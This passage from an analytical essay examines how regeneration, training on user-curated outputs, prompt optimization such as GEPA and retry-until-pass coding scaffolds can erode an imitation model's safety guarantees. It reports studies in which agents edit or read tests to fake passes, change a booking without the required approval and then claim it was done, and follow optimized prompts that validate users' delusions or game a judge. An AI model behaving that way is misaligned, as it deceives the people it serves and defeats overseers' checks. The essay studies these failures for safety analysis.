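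### Do people pick the safer answer?

Most users who regenerate want a better answer, and few are trying to extract a newspaper article. Because people throw bad answers away, their choices should make a system safer. By the multiplier from the previous section, this happens whenever users reject harmful answers more often than they reject answers in general, which requires them to see the flaw and dislike it.

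Regenerating makes a user more likely to end up with a wrong answer when he selects for a trait that is more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Suppose 10% of a model's answers to some question are wrong. Suppose also that 80% of the wrong answers sound completely confident, but only 30% of the right ones do, because the right ones mention exceptions. A user who regenerates until he gets a confident answer will get a wrong one 23% of the time, more than twice the rate in a single call.

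Flattery is a flaw that the user wants. Suppose a novelist asks whether her manuscript is ready to send out. It isn't, and the AI tells her so in 85% of its answers. If she draws up to five answers and stops at the first yes, she gets a yes 56% of the time.

No public study seems to have measured whether regeneration makes flattery more common. The closest evidence comes from Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*. Their program drew 20 replies from the chatbot BlenderBot and kept the one that a classifier, trained on real conversations, rated most likely to get a certain reaction from a person. The choice of reaction made a large difference:

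| What the classifier looked for | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies | Lead over baseline with human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 17% | 9% | – |
| Any answer at all | 24.5% | 12.5% | −1 point |
| An answer of at least 20 words | 17% | 12.5% | +12 points |
| A joyful answer of at least 5 words | 8.5% | 6% | +9.5 points |

Selecting for joy halved the share of controversial replies, while selecting for any answer at all raised it by almost half. Human judges most liked the version that selected for long answers, even though it was less friendly than the baseline. With 20 candidates, selection could have multiplied a trait's frequency by up to 20, but the actual multipliers for these two traits ranged only from 0.5 to about 1.4. A classifier stands in for users here, and a user who wants something specific can select much harder.

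Some users want the harmful answer. Liu and colleagues looked at the prompts in LMSYS whose answers users had praised, and found that many were attempts to make the model break its rules. The users praised the model to get it to continue. User choice is therefore a reasonable filter for visible flaws that people dislike, but anyone relying on it in a safety case would need to know who the users were and what they could see.

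### When the chosen answers become training data

People also post the answers they choose, and developers collect them for training. Language models were trained on text selected by users before most people had a chatbot. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, the site's measure of approval. With generated content, users filter the model's own outputs in the same way. The image generator Midjourney offers four pictures per request, the user enlarges a favourite, and the training dataset JourneyDB includes only enlarged pictures.

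Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this repeats. In each round, the current model draws K outputs x₁, …, x_K. Every output x has a reward r(x), a number for how much users like it, and the user picks output x_k with probability

e^r(x_k) / (e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)).

Users favour outputs they like but don't always pick the best of their K tries. The next model learns to reproduce their picks exactly. Its probability for any output is the previous model's probability times a factor below K, which is consistent with the general limit on choosing among K tries.

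The paper proves that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r*),

where Var(e^r) is the variance of e^r under the current model and r* is the highest reward available. So the average keeps rising as long as some outputs are more popular than others. In the long run every output has the top reward, and the variance falls to zero. Variety doesn't vanish completely, because outputs that tie for the top reward keep their original proportions among themselves. Everything else disappears.

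Flattery can spread quickly even if no developer chooses it and no user regenerates more than a few times. Suppose 15% of the first model's answers to the novelist's question are flattering, K is four, and users are twice as likely to pick any given flattering answer as any given frank one. The second model then flatters in 22% of its answers. The share rises to 69% after five rounds and 97% after ten.

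Ferbach and colleagues showed that when K is very large, t rounds have the same effect as one run of reinforcement learning from human feedback (the standard method for training a model towards what people prefer) with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. This penalty keeps the model close to the original, so each additional round lets it move a little further away.

Selection can also favour things that nobody meant to select for. In one experiment, researchers generated small pictures in ten classes, such as airplanes and cats, and used a rule that favoured those a classifier recognized with confidence, whatever the class. The class frequencies still drifted further apart with every round, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

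Mixing in real data limits the damage. Let s be the share of selected outputs in each round's training data, with the rest coming from the original distribution. If M is the largest density ratio between the current model and the original, then after the next round it is at most

(1 − s) + s · K · M.

When s is below 1/K, the ratio never exceeds (1 − s)/(1 − sK), no matter how many rounds follow. With four candidates and 20% selected outputs, this cap is 4, and the flattering share in the example settles at 17%. Ferbach and colleagues state their result as a limit on KL divergence, which is log 4 here. As before, a KL limit protects less against rare events than a cap on the density ratio.

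Their model assumes that users' tastes stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let those tastes drift towards whatever the current model produces. If the model trains only on selected outputs, the system can end up with a single kind of output, whichever kind has a large enough lead at the start. In an experiment with the same ten classes of pictures, airplanes rose from about 10% to more than 95% of the output in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes. Cats took over when users initially preferred cats.

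Wei and colleagues also proved that with enough real data the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point. At the strength of preference used in the experiments, the theorem's condition holds only if selected outputs make up less than one in ten billion training examples. In practice, the system was still stable with 10% selected outputs. With 50%, four classes that users hadn't favoured at the start fell from about 10% each to between 5.9% and 7.7% after 20 rounds.

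Neither paper describes how a company trains a chatbot today, but developers have begun to learn from users' repeated attempts. Irvine and colleagues trained a scoring model to predict which replies Chai users would not regenerate. Using it to choose among four replies raised the share of users still active after 30 days by about 25%. Jin and colleagues had a model rewrite answers that users were dissatisfied with, following the users' feedback, and then trained it to prefer the rewrites. They instructed the model to respect safety guidelines even if the user suggested otherwise. This removes some of the worst selections but not the subtler preference for agreeing with the user.

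A model trained on answers that users selected no longer imitates the original demonstrator. Suppose a company has a model that imitates a pharmacist, and trains a second model on the answers patients kept, each chosen from four. The pharmacist approved the double dose once in a million answers, but that approval can now make up four in a million of the training examples. A perfect imitator of those examples would give it just as often, and patients could still regenerate its answers. If every later model is trained the same way, the upper limit on how often it approves the double dose grows fourfold each time, and after ten rounds the limit rules out nothing. Each model could still satisfy its guarantee, because the guarantee is relative to the data that model learned from. An auditor would have to go back to the pharmacist's own answers to notice the change.

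## Prompt search: choosing the situation in which the model imitates

A patient who regenerates an answer keeps the question fixed and chooses among the outputs. A prompt optimizer instead chooses the text that the model will see, and each later answer comes from a single call with that text. The finished assistant may never retry, in which case its logs contain no record of the selection.

A pharmacy chain might put the pharmacist's imitator on its website and run an optimizer to find the standing instructions that earn the best patient ratings. Patients like short answers without warnings, so the winning prompt would ask for them. The earlier patient who regenerated until he got such an answer had about a one in 20,000 risk of a mistaken approval. If the new prompt only restricts the model to that style, every patient would run the same risk on the first try.

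Choosing among n outputs raises an output's probability at most n-fold. Changing the prompt has no such limit and may well raise it by more. An answer that the model gives once in a million calls under one prompt can be its usual answer under another.

### How GEPA finds a prompt

Programs of this kind have existed for several years, under names such as OPRO, EvoPrompt, TextGrad and MIPROv2. Much of the recent research uses GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto), which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *GEPA*. It needs a simple starting prompt, a set of example tasks, a scoring function and a budget of runs. It sets some tasks aside for validation and uses the others for feedback. Then it repeats four steps:

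1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool, which at first holds only the starting prompt.
2. It runs the system on a small random batch of feedback tasks. It records the model's reasoning, tool calls and outputs, along with the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads this record, works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a revised prompt.
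4. GEPA runs the same batch with the revised prompt. If the score improves, the prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on every validation task. Otherwise GEPA discards it.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best average score on the validation tasks.

The "Pareto" in the name refers to step 1. GEPA records which prompts scored highest on each validation task. It drops any prompt that another one beats or matches on every task, then picks at random among the rest, favouring prompts that lead on more tasks. So a prompt with a mediocre average can still be picked if it alone solves some hard task. On four benchmarks with the small model Qwen3 8B, this rule gained 12.4 points over the starting prompts, while always revising the best prompt so far gained 6.1.

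Over six benchmarks, GEPA raised Qwen3 8B's average score from 45.2 to 54.9. Reinforcement learning raised it to 48.9, using 24,000 runs per benchmark where GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. On a set of competition mathematics problems, however, reinforcement learning scored 38 and GEPA scored 32. The prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score by nine points. So a developer who swaps the model but keeps the prompt may keep much of the prompt's effect, good or bad.

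Later results are more mixed. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) tested GEPA on two newer models. GEPA raised their accuracy on mathematics problems from 82.8% to 90.4% and from 85.2% to 90.8%, but it helped neither model on questions that require combining several documents. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), which covers 141 optimization runs, MIPROv2's prompts were less accurate than the original more than half the time.

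The number of runs is a poor measure of how far a prompt moves the model. *AdaGEPA* (2026) describes a variant of GEPA that used half as many runs as the standard version on a dialogue task and found better prompts. The number of tries caps the selection factor for independent retries, but for prompt search it does so only under an assumption about where the candidate prompts come from.

### A guarantee for every prompt, or for the average prompt

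Let r(x) be the probability that a single call with prompt x gives a harmful output, where x includes both the standing instructions and the user's question. Prompt search does not weaken a guarantee that r(x) ≤ ε for all x, because the optimizer's final prompt is one of these x. Its risk is at most ε, however many candidates the optimizer tried and whatever objective it used.

A guarantee on average states only that r(X) has mean ε when X is a random prompt from ordinary use. Markov's inequality says how much this allows. If a quantity is never negative, the share of cases in which it reaches some level t is at most its average divided by t:

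P(r(X) ≥ t) ≤ ε/t.

Suppose ordinary users write the prompt x with probability q. Then r(X) reaches the level r(x) with probability at least q, so q ≤ ε/r(x), or

r(x) ≤ ε/q.

A prompt that ordinary users write with probability q can therefore have up to 1/q times the average risk.

The same inequality covers a search over M candidates. Drawing one uniformly at random gives each a probability of 1/M, so the worst candidate has at most M times the average risk. If the candidates are random ordinary prompts, their average risk is ε in expectation, so the expected risk of the worst candidate is at most Mε.

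Neither limit can be improved without knowing more about the model. Suppose one prompt, which makes up one in a million ordinary prompts, always produces harm, and the others never do. The average risk is one in a million, but using that prompt makes harm certain, which is a million times the average risk. A search over 1,000 random prompts has about a 0.1% chance of including it.

Choosing the best of 1,000 answers has the same 0.1% limit, but the failures are distributed differently. With 1,000 tries per answer, each delivered answer carries up to a 0.1% risk. If 1,000 developers each search 1,000 prompts, and their optimizers select the bad one, on average one developer deploys an assistant that fails on every call, while the other 999 see no problem.

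### Where the limits stop helping

In practice, M, the number of candidate prompts, is modest. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, ran GEPA with a budget of 2,250 runs and ended with a pool of 91 prompts in one setting and nine in another. Each proposal uses at least one run, so M can't exceed 2,250 even if it includes rejected proposals. If the average risk were one in a million, the expected risk of the worst candidate would be at most about 0.2%.

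But this calculation assumes that the candidates are ordinary prompts, whereas a language model writes GEPA's prompts after reading what scored well. If this process makes some prompts up to W times as likely as ordinary users do, the limit grows to W·M·ε, and nobody knows W. The other limit, 1/q times the average, is too high to rule anything out when the prompt is long. In one of Agrawal and colleagues' examples, GEPA turned a one-line instruction into a page of advice on how to write search queries. If the writer of a 300-word prompt had only two equally likely words to choose from at each point, the probability q of the exact text would be about 5 × 10⁻⁹¹.

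If the model has the same risk under every prompt that asks for short answers without warnings, then q can be the share of all such prompts, not just of one exact wording. If they make up one in 1,000 ordinary prompts, the risk is at most 1,000 times the average. Using this bound requires knowing that the model treats the whole group alike, and language models are notoriously sensitive to small changes in wording.

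A developer who compares only average scores before and after a prompt revision can miss many changes on individual questions. Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, tracked individual questions while an optimizer revised a prompt. In five of nine set-ups, the number of questions whose outcome changed was at least five times the net change. In one case, 17 outcomes changed, but the net change was a single question.

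### Why imitation training supplies the average kind

Imitation training reduces a KL divergence averaged over what people wrote, so a type of prompt that makes up a share q of the examples counts only in proportion to q. If the average is δ, the divergence on that type of prompt can be as high as δ/q, by Markov's inequality. For example, the average can be 0.001 nats while the divergence is 100 nats on prompts that make up one in 100,000 examples. The training data put no limit on the divergence for prompts that nobody wrote, where the model's behaviour depends on how it generalises.

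Testing usually averages over prompts too, as with the failure rate of about one in 200 discussed earlier. The optimizer's target is also an average, which Agrawal and colleagues define as the expected score over a distribution of tasks. A prompt can do well on all three measures and still be disastrous for one kind of question.

The help-seeking imitator is the exception, because its limit relative to the demonstrator holds in every situation as long as the true model of her is among its leading candidates. An optimizer could not break this limit by searching prompts, although strange prompts would probably make the imitator ask for help more often.

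Even then, the search could choose a situation in which the person is likely to make a mistake. If the prompt says that a doctor has already checked the dose, the real pharmacist might approve a wrong dose half the time, and a perfect imitator would do the same. The guarantee would still hold, because it compares the imitator with the pharmacist under that prompt, but it would be of little use to a patient whose dose no doctor had checked.

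System prompts change safety-relevant behaviour in real models. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) found that, when the user's request was kept fixed, varying the system prompt had a larger and more consistent effect on how readily models refused than on how well their refusals separated unsafe requests from safe ones. An optimizer scored on helpful answers could therefore make a model less ready to refuse in general, and its score would show only the benefit unless the tests included harmful requests.

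Prompt search can make a system more or less safe, depending on what the optimizer measures. It can make it safer when the score covers the relevant risk. For example, one benchmark used by Agrawal and colleagues tests whether a system can get help from an outside model while protecting the user's private information, and their prompt optimizer, GEPA, raised GPT-4.1 Mini's score on it from 78.6 to 94.5.

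### The best score is partly luck

An optimizer can only compare estimates of how good its prompts are. Suppose it tries 200 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and scores each on its own 50 examples. The standard error of each score is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), or 6.5 percentage points. The best of 200 independent scores is on average about 2.75 standard errors above the mean, or near 88% by a normal approximation (the exact figure is about 87%). The winner therefore seems about 18 points better than average, although its true accuracy is still 70%.

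Giummarra and colleagues give a rough formula for this effect when k equally good candidates compete against a starting prompt on n examples:

apparent gain ≈ (σ/√n) · √(2 ln k),

where σ is the standard deviation, across examples, of the difference in score between a candidate and the starting prompt. The gain grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The formula somewhat overstates the effect for small k. Candidates that share the same examples, as GEPA's do, also tend to be lucky or unlucky together, which reduces the gain further.

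In real searches, validation scores have overstated the gain, especially when there were few validation questions. In Hu and Tang's experiments, GEPA gained 38.8 points on 16 validation questions from a task of sorting questions by type, but only 19.2 points on 600 questions that the search had never used. On a set of banking enquiries, the apparent gain was 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. With 256 validation questions, the apparent and real gains differed by at most three points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) reports a milder case, in which a search on 24 validation tasks raised the score on 500 new tasks from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than in validation.

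A prompt whose score was inflated by luck isn't necessarily a bad prompt. In Hu and Tang's tests of GEPA, larger validation sets made the reported gain more accurate but didn't make the final prompt detectably better. Scoring a candidate on a small set took fewer evaluations, so GEPA could try many more candidates with the same budget. Lucky scores mostly cause developers to overestimate the prompt, though sometimes the prompt is worse as well. In one of Giummarra and colleagues' runs, an optimizer called SkillOpt raised its selection score from 0.620 to 0.776 while performance on new questions fell by about three points.

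A safety claim depends on the developer's estimate of how often the assistant fails, and prompt search can make that estimate too low. Suppose that each of 200 prompts produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, and a developer tests each on its own 50 requests and keeps the one with the fewest failures. There is a 64% chance that at least one prompt passes all 50 tests, in which case the developer would report zero failures for an assistant that fails on 10% of requests.

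The remedy takes fairly little extra testing. Hu and Tang scored the starting prompt and the final one on 64 examples not used in the selection. This removed the average bias in the reported gain, though single estimates were still off by about six points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes measuring the whole procedure of tuning and then deploying, and offers a statistical method for reporting the result when a search reuses benchmark questions.

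### When the score is wrong

Fresh examples correct for luck, but not for a scorer that rewards the wrong thing, because it will do the same on the fresh examples. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports cases from months of running prompt optimizers in production on contract analysis, legal compliance and code quality. The scores came largely from a judge, a language model that grades another model's answers.

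One judge compared the system's explanations with those of human reviewers. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every explanation opened with boilerplate full of terms that the judge rewarded. The judge's pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Nobody had told the optimizer which terms to use. It kept the changes that scored well, and adding those terms was easier than improving the legal analysis.

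Tuning the judge was similarly disappointing. Wahi's team revised the prompt of a code-quality judge until its ratings exactly matched the reference ratings for 12 (80%) of the 15 software directories used for tuning. On the full suite of 54, the same prompt matched 51.9%. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. Part of the drop may come from the reference ratings, because senior engineers rated the 15 directories while a model calibrated against those engineers rated the other 39.

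In two other cases, optimization made the system worse. In one, the data wrongly marked a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses, so the optimizer deleted the correct tax rules from the prompt. In the other, an early prototype, the optimizer replaced a judge's entire grading guide with a placeholder. The software could no longer read the judge's replies and silently gave every item a 3 out of 5. A constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the optimizer selected the broken prompt.

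This evidence comes from one system. All of its models belonged to a single family, each result came from a single run, and most test suites had fewer than 20 cases. Outsiders can't reproduce the results because the software is private. The evidence shows that these failures happen in real use, but not how often.

### Weights, outputs and prompts compared

In a second paper, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), Wahi compares three ways of pushing a language model towards a higher score. Training changes its weights, selection chooses among its outputs, and prompt search changes its instructions. An imperfect score can mislead all three, but they differ in what limits the change and in what a reviewer can inspect:

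| | Weights | Outputs | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the optimizer changes | The model's parameters | Which sampled answer to keep | Instructions, examples or stored notes |
| What lasts afterwards | A new model | The scorer and the selection rule | A text that later calls reuse |
| What limits the shift in behaviour | Any penalty or stopping rule that the trainer adds | The number of samples | Nothing that follows from the prompt's length alone |
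| What a reviewer can inspect | Parameters, which are hard to interpret | The candidates and the choices made | The wording |

The third row matters most for a guarantee. A developer can cap the length of a prompt or the number of edits per round, but such a cap doesn't limit the density ratio, because a single added line can change behaviour more than a page of advice.

Wahi argues that prompt search, selection and training have no fixed ranking of danger, and illustrates this with a toy model of five possible outputs. When the score overrated two rare, poor outputs, best-of-n selection first raised true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowered it towards 0.10 as the number of samples grew. A restricted family of changes, standing in for prompts, ended at 0.60 because it couldn't concentrate entirely on the worst output. When the score instead overrated a common bad output, the same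 restricted family drove true quality down to 0.04. The toy model involves no real prompts, but it shows why the danger depends on whether the optimizer can reach the outputs that the score gets wrong.

Real systems often combine these methods. Best-of-n then raises an output's probability at most n-fold from its level under the optimized prompt, not the original one. Suppose the new instructions have raised the chance of approving the double dose from one in a million to one in 1,000. A patient who then draws five answers can raise it to at most 0.5%, which is 5,000 times the original chance.

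### Can a reviewer just read the prompt?

Unlike a model's weights, a prompt is plain text that a person can read before anyone uses it. If an optimizer has learned a harmful strategy, the strategy should appear in the instructions.

Biddulph and Carroll make the best case for this in *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible*. They ran GEPA in three settings with deliberately flawed scores. In one, the score rewarded agreeing with users' delusions only if the users tended to trust AI uncritically. One of the resulting prompts explicitly told the model to debunk the beliefs of sceptical users and validate those of trusting ones. In all three settings, most prompts that caused frequent cheating described it openly. Models that had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their written reasoning. When the researchers had a language model delete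 the instructions that encouraged cheating, cheating fell and true performance rose.

In a few cases, the clean-up removed the main description of the cheating but left harmless-looking remnants that still encouraged it. For example, an instruction to use jargon such as "Quantum" and "Surveillance" tended to make the model confirm users' delusions. Biddulph and Carroll also note that a prompt needn't mention a behaviour that the model already shows unprompted. This is a serious gap for an imitator, because a reviewer who reads the pharmacy's prompt won't find the mistakes that come from the model's training.

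A search can also find prompts whose wording gives little clue to their effect. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) had a model write prompts about tone, ritual or persona while avoiding any word related to the task. Searching about 100 candidates per benchmark was enough to find effective ones. Averaged over seven benchmarks, these prompts beat those from PromptWizard, an optimizer that does write about the task, on three of four models. On the largest model, they averaged 73.2%, compared with 68.0% for PromptWizard.

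Some of that advantage may come from better-formatted answers, since the largest model scored only 83% on grade-school mathematics with a standard prompt, which is surprisingly low for its size. Formatting is a less likely explanation for the steering results. Prompts about the theme of being first made models choose option A more often than a direct command to always pick the first answer did. An alert reviewer might wonder about that theme, because the researchers had asked for it, but few would guess that it has a stronger effect than the command.

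Reviewers also have trouble predicting ordinary side effects. In Wahi's production system, a language model reviewed each proposed prompt change before it took effect. Over roughly 50 rounds, the reviewer approved six changes that then lowered the measured pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. A human expert might do better, but would face the same difficulty, because a prompt's text doesn't show how the model will respond.

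Reading the final prompt is worth doing because it takes little effort and catches strategies that the prompt states openly. But only the model's answers under that prompt can establish that r(x) is small for it. Prompt search has one advantage over a patient's regenerations here, because the final prompt is a saved text that a developer can run again on as many new questions as the safety claim requires.

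## Retrying until a check passes

A prompt optimizer finishes its search before anyone uses the assistant, whereas coding tools select outputs during use. A coding tool's scaffold asks a model for a change to a program, then runs tests on it or has a second model judge it. If the change fails, the scaffold discards it and asks again, so the user receives only a change that passed.

### Does the user know how many attempts there were?

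Some tools let the user choose how many attempts to run. *Codex CLI features* describes a setting that lets users request one to four attempts at a task from OpenAI's coding agent Codex. At launch, the user made the final choice, according to an OpenAI notice quoted in the forum thread *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*. According to a reply in the thread *Can someone explain what this Use Multiple Models toggle actually does*, the code editor Cursor runs a task on several models at once, and the user picks one of the results. With different models, the np limit becomes the sum of their separate probabilities. *Best of N* describes Coder's agent Mux, which launches as many sub-agents as the user requests and then combines their work into one result. The np limit doesn't cover that result, because it may be a new text rather than one of the n candidates.

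Other tools can make the attempts automatically. Bernstein's *Best-of-N delegation* describes software that can start several agents in parallel when a task is tagged "complex" or "ambiguous". The software scores the candidates by tests, code style, the size of the change and a language model's assessment. It then merges the winner and deletes the other candidates' working copies, so a colleague who reads only the merged code sees a single attempt.

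A user who asked for three attempts still doesn't know how many rounds of testing took place, because each attempt can contain many. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied what coding agents do after their own tests pass. The open model Qwen3.6-27B ran about 18 more commands after its first pass, mostly further tests, new test scripts and cleanup.

### Every fifth delivery is wrong

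Suppose an attempt at some coding task is right 20% of the time, wrong but good enough to pass the tests 5% of the time, and fails the tests 75% of the time. A wrong answer that passes is a false pass. If the software retries independently and delivers the first answer that passes, the outcomes are:

| Tries allowed | Right answer | Wrong answer | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
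| 3 | 46% | 12% | 42% |
| 10 | 75% | 19% | 6% |
| Unlimited | 80% | 20% | 0% |

With unlimited retries, the software is four times as likely to deliver a wrong answer as with a single try. This is the factor 1/a from before, since the acceptance rate a is 25%. Retrying lets the software deliver an answer when it would otherwise have failed, but one in five delivered answers is wrong however many tries it allows.

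Let c be the probability that an attempt is both right and accepted. The probability of delivering a right answer within n tries is c times the earlier factor for capped retries, as Iyengar (2026) showed in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*:

(c/a) · (1 − (1 − a)^n).

It rises towards c/a, here 80%, but never exceeds it. The formula is the same if the software first draws all n answers and then picks one at random from those that passed.

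Only a better check or a better model raises the ceiling on how often delivered answers are right. The tests in the example reject 15 out of 16 wrong answers, but if a weaker model is right only 2% of the time, 75% of the answers it delivers are still wrong. Wrong answers that pass the tests make up 6.1% of its attempts, three times as many as its right answers. It also needs about 12 tries per delivered answer, compared with four for the better model.

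### What Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) looked for this ceiling in HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming exercises. Each exercise comes with a few unit tests, which run the program on sample inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Other researchers had already added many more tests to both sets, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The study used the original tests as the check and the extended tests to determine whether a solution was correct. It collected at least 200 solutions per exercise from each model on HumanEval+, and 50 on MBPP+.

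Among solutions that passed the original tests, weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones. Across several model families, this share fell almost linearly as single-try accuracy rose. For many weaker models, a solution that passed was less likely to be right than a single try from GPT-4o, so they couldn't match one call to GPT-4o even with unlimited free retries.

False passes often contained ordinary mistakes. One exercise was to return the positive numbers in a list, and one false pass also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests contained only whole numbers, so this solution passed. False passes also followed instructions about naming, line length and comments less often than correct solutions did.

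The researchers then added a penalty for false passes. A right solution scored 1, a wrong one lost a fixed amount, and delivering nothing scored zero. Tries carried no penalty. When a wrong solution lost four times what a right one gained, the best cap was five tries or fewer for all four models they plotted. Across their settings, the best cap was often below ten, and with a large enough penalty it was zero. The pattern was weaker for some models, including the Code Llama family, whose false passes grew more slowly and whose best caps were higher.

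### Why later passes are less reliable

If every task is like the example above, it is odd for five tries to be the best cap. An answer that passes on the fifth try is as likely to be right as one that passes on the first. Either is worth 0.8 − 0.2C on average, where a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one −C. The software should retry until something passes if C is below 4 and never start if C is above 4, so no cap in between can be best.

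The cap arises because tasks differ in difficulty. In Stroebl and colleagues' data, most exercises were either easy or hard for a given model. The model solves the easy ones within a few tries, so the tasks it is still retrying after several failures are mainly the hard ones, where an answer that passes the check is more likely to be wrong.

Their theoretical model shows how quickly this happens. With values observed for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, 58% of exercises are easy and the model gets them right 87% of the time. The other 42% are hard, and it gets those right 13% of the time. The tests accept every right solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the model try by try gives:

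| Try | Exercises that reach it | Share of those that are hard | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 42% | 16% |
| 2 | 33% | 83% | 42% |
| 3 | 18% | 97% | 58% |
| 4 | 12% | 99.5% | 62% |

With unlimited retries, the user gets a wrong solution to 28% of the exercises, compared with 11% for a single try. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a right one does good, a second try still helps on average, but a third doesn't. A user who knew that an answer had passed on the fourth try would have good reason to distrust it, even though it passed the same tests as a first-try answer.

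All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Iyengar repeated the HumanEval+ analysis for 17 of them and measured the chance that a wrong solution passes. This rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The result is compatible with the finding that weaker models have more false passes, because a strong model produces few wrong solutions. If Vicuna-7B is right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 87%, false passes make up 12% of Vicuna-7B's passes and only 4% of GPT-4o's.

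### Tests on real software

False passes also occur in much larger tasks. SWE-bench is a collection of real bug reports from open-source projects, and the tests that came with each original fix serve as the check. The review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 project that added tests to SWE-bench and found 345 patches that had wrongly counted as passing.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, audited SWE-Gym, a similar collection for training agents. They examined 1,854 different patches that a small model had written and that passed the tests. They counted a patch as a false pass only if language models from two companies judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. They found that 26.1% were false passes and another 37.3% were undetermined. Two of the researchers checked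 15 of the false passes by hand, and one agreed with 10 and the other with 12, so the 26.1% figure may be somewhat too high. But the rule also misses patches that only fail to finish the job, which biases the figure downward.

In this audit, difficulty mattered much less. At every level of difficulty, between 19% and 36% of passing patches were false passes, so a pass was not safe even on easy tasks. The account by Stroebl and colleagues may therefore fit short exercises better than repairs to large programs.

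Zhang and colleagues also found the opposite error, a test that rejects correct fixes, for example because it calls a function that isn't named in the bug report. In a sample of the original collection, 74% of the tasks that the model never solved had such a test, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. Retrying is a poor response to such a test because the software discards correct fixes until an attempt happens to match the test. A long series of failures can therefore mean that the check is broken rather than that the task is hard.

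Agents also test their own work before they submit it. Yang and colleagues replayed recorded runs and scored the patch at each point with hidden tests. In 386 new runs, submitting a patch as soon as it had passed the agent's own tests twice would have saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share of solved tasks by about one percentage point, though the researchers couldn't rule out a drop of more than two points.

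Where no tests exist, developers often use another language model as the judge, and adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar analysed the verdicts of eight such judges on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six judges. Replacing one verdict with the majority of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. The same change cut that share by a quarter on GPQA, a set of science questions, so a developer has to measure the effect for each kind of task.

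What the check looks at also matters. In Microsoft's *ThinkingBox* (2026), a traveller asks an agent to change a hotel booking, and company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, the open model Qwen3.8-27B changed the booking without approval and told the traveller it was done. A judge who read only the reply would probably have passed these attempts. Microsoft's check instead compares the records the agent leaves behind with what the policy allows.

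### Passing without doing the task

The false passes discussed so far were unintentional. An agent can also cheat on the check, by editing the tests or writing a program that recognises them, and retrying until the check passes strongly selects for such attempts.

If a programmer gives up and fakes a pass once in 1,000 attempts, a perfect imitator does so equally often. On an ordinary task, where half of all attempts pass honestly, software that retries until a check passes delivers a fake about once in 500 tasks. On a task so hard that only one attempt in 1,000 passes honestly, half of all deliveries are fakes. The imitator's guarantee holds for every call in both cases, but retrying multiplies the rate of fakes by about 2 in the first case and by 500 in the second, where almost nothing else passes.

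Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, tested the extreme case in which no honest attempt can pass. They changed the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the instructions and told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass was a cheat. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value was wrong, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. On short exercises with one wrong value, it passed only 2.9%. If that rate applied equally to every exercise, making up to ten fresh attempts at each and keeping the first pass would raise it to about 25%.

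How often the agents cheated depended heavily on the set-up. Hiding the tests reduced cheating almost to zero, though the agents then solved fewer of the original tasks. When the models could stop and flag a task for a human, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. A retry loop usually lacks this option and counts an agent's report that the tests are wrong as another failure.

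These models are now more than a year old. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, tested five newer ones on 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The researchers planted a directory with the reference solution and the tests, then recorded whether the agent opened either. The table gives the share of runs in which it did:

| Model | No warning | General warning against unintended solutions | Told not to read the directory |
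|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

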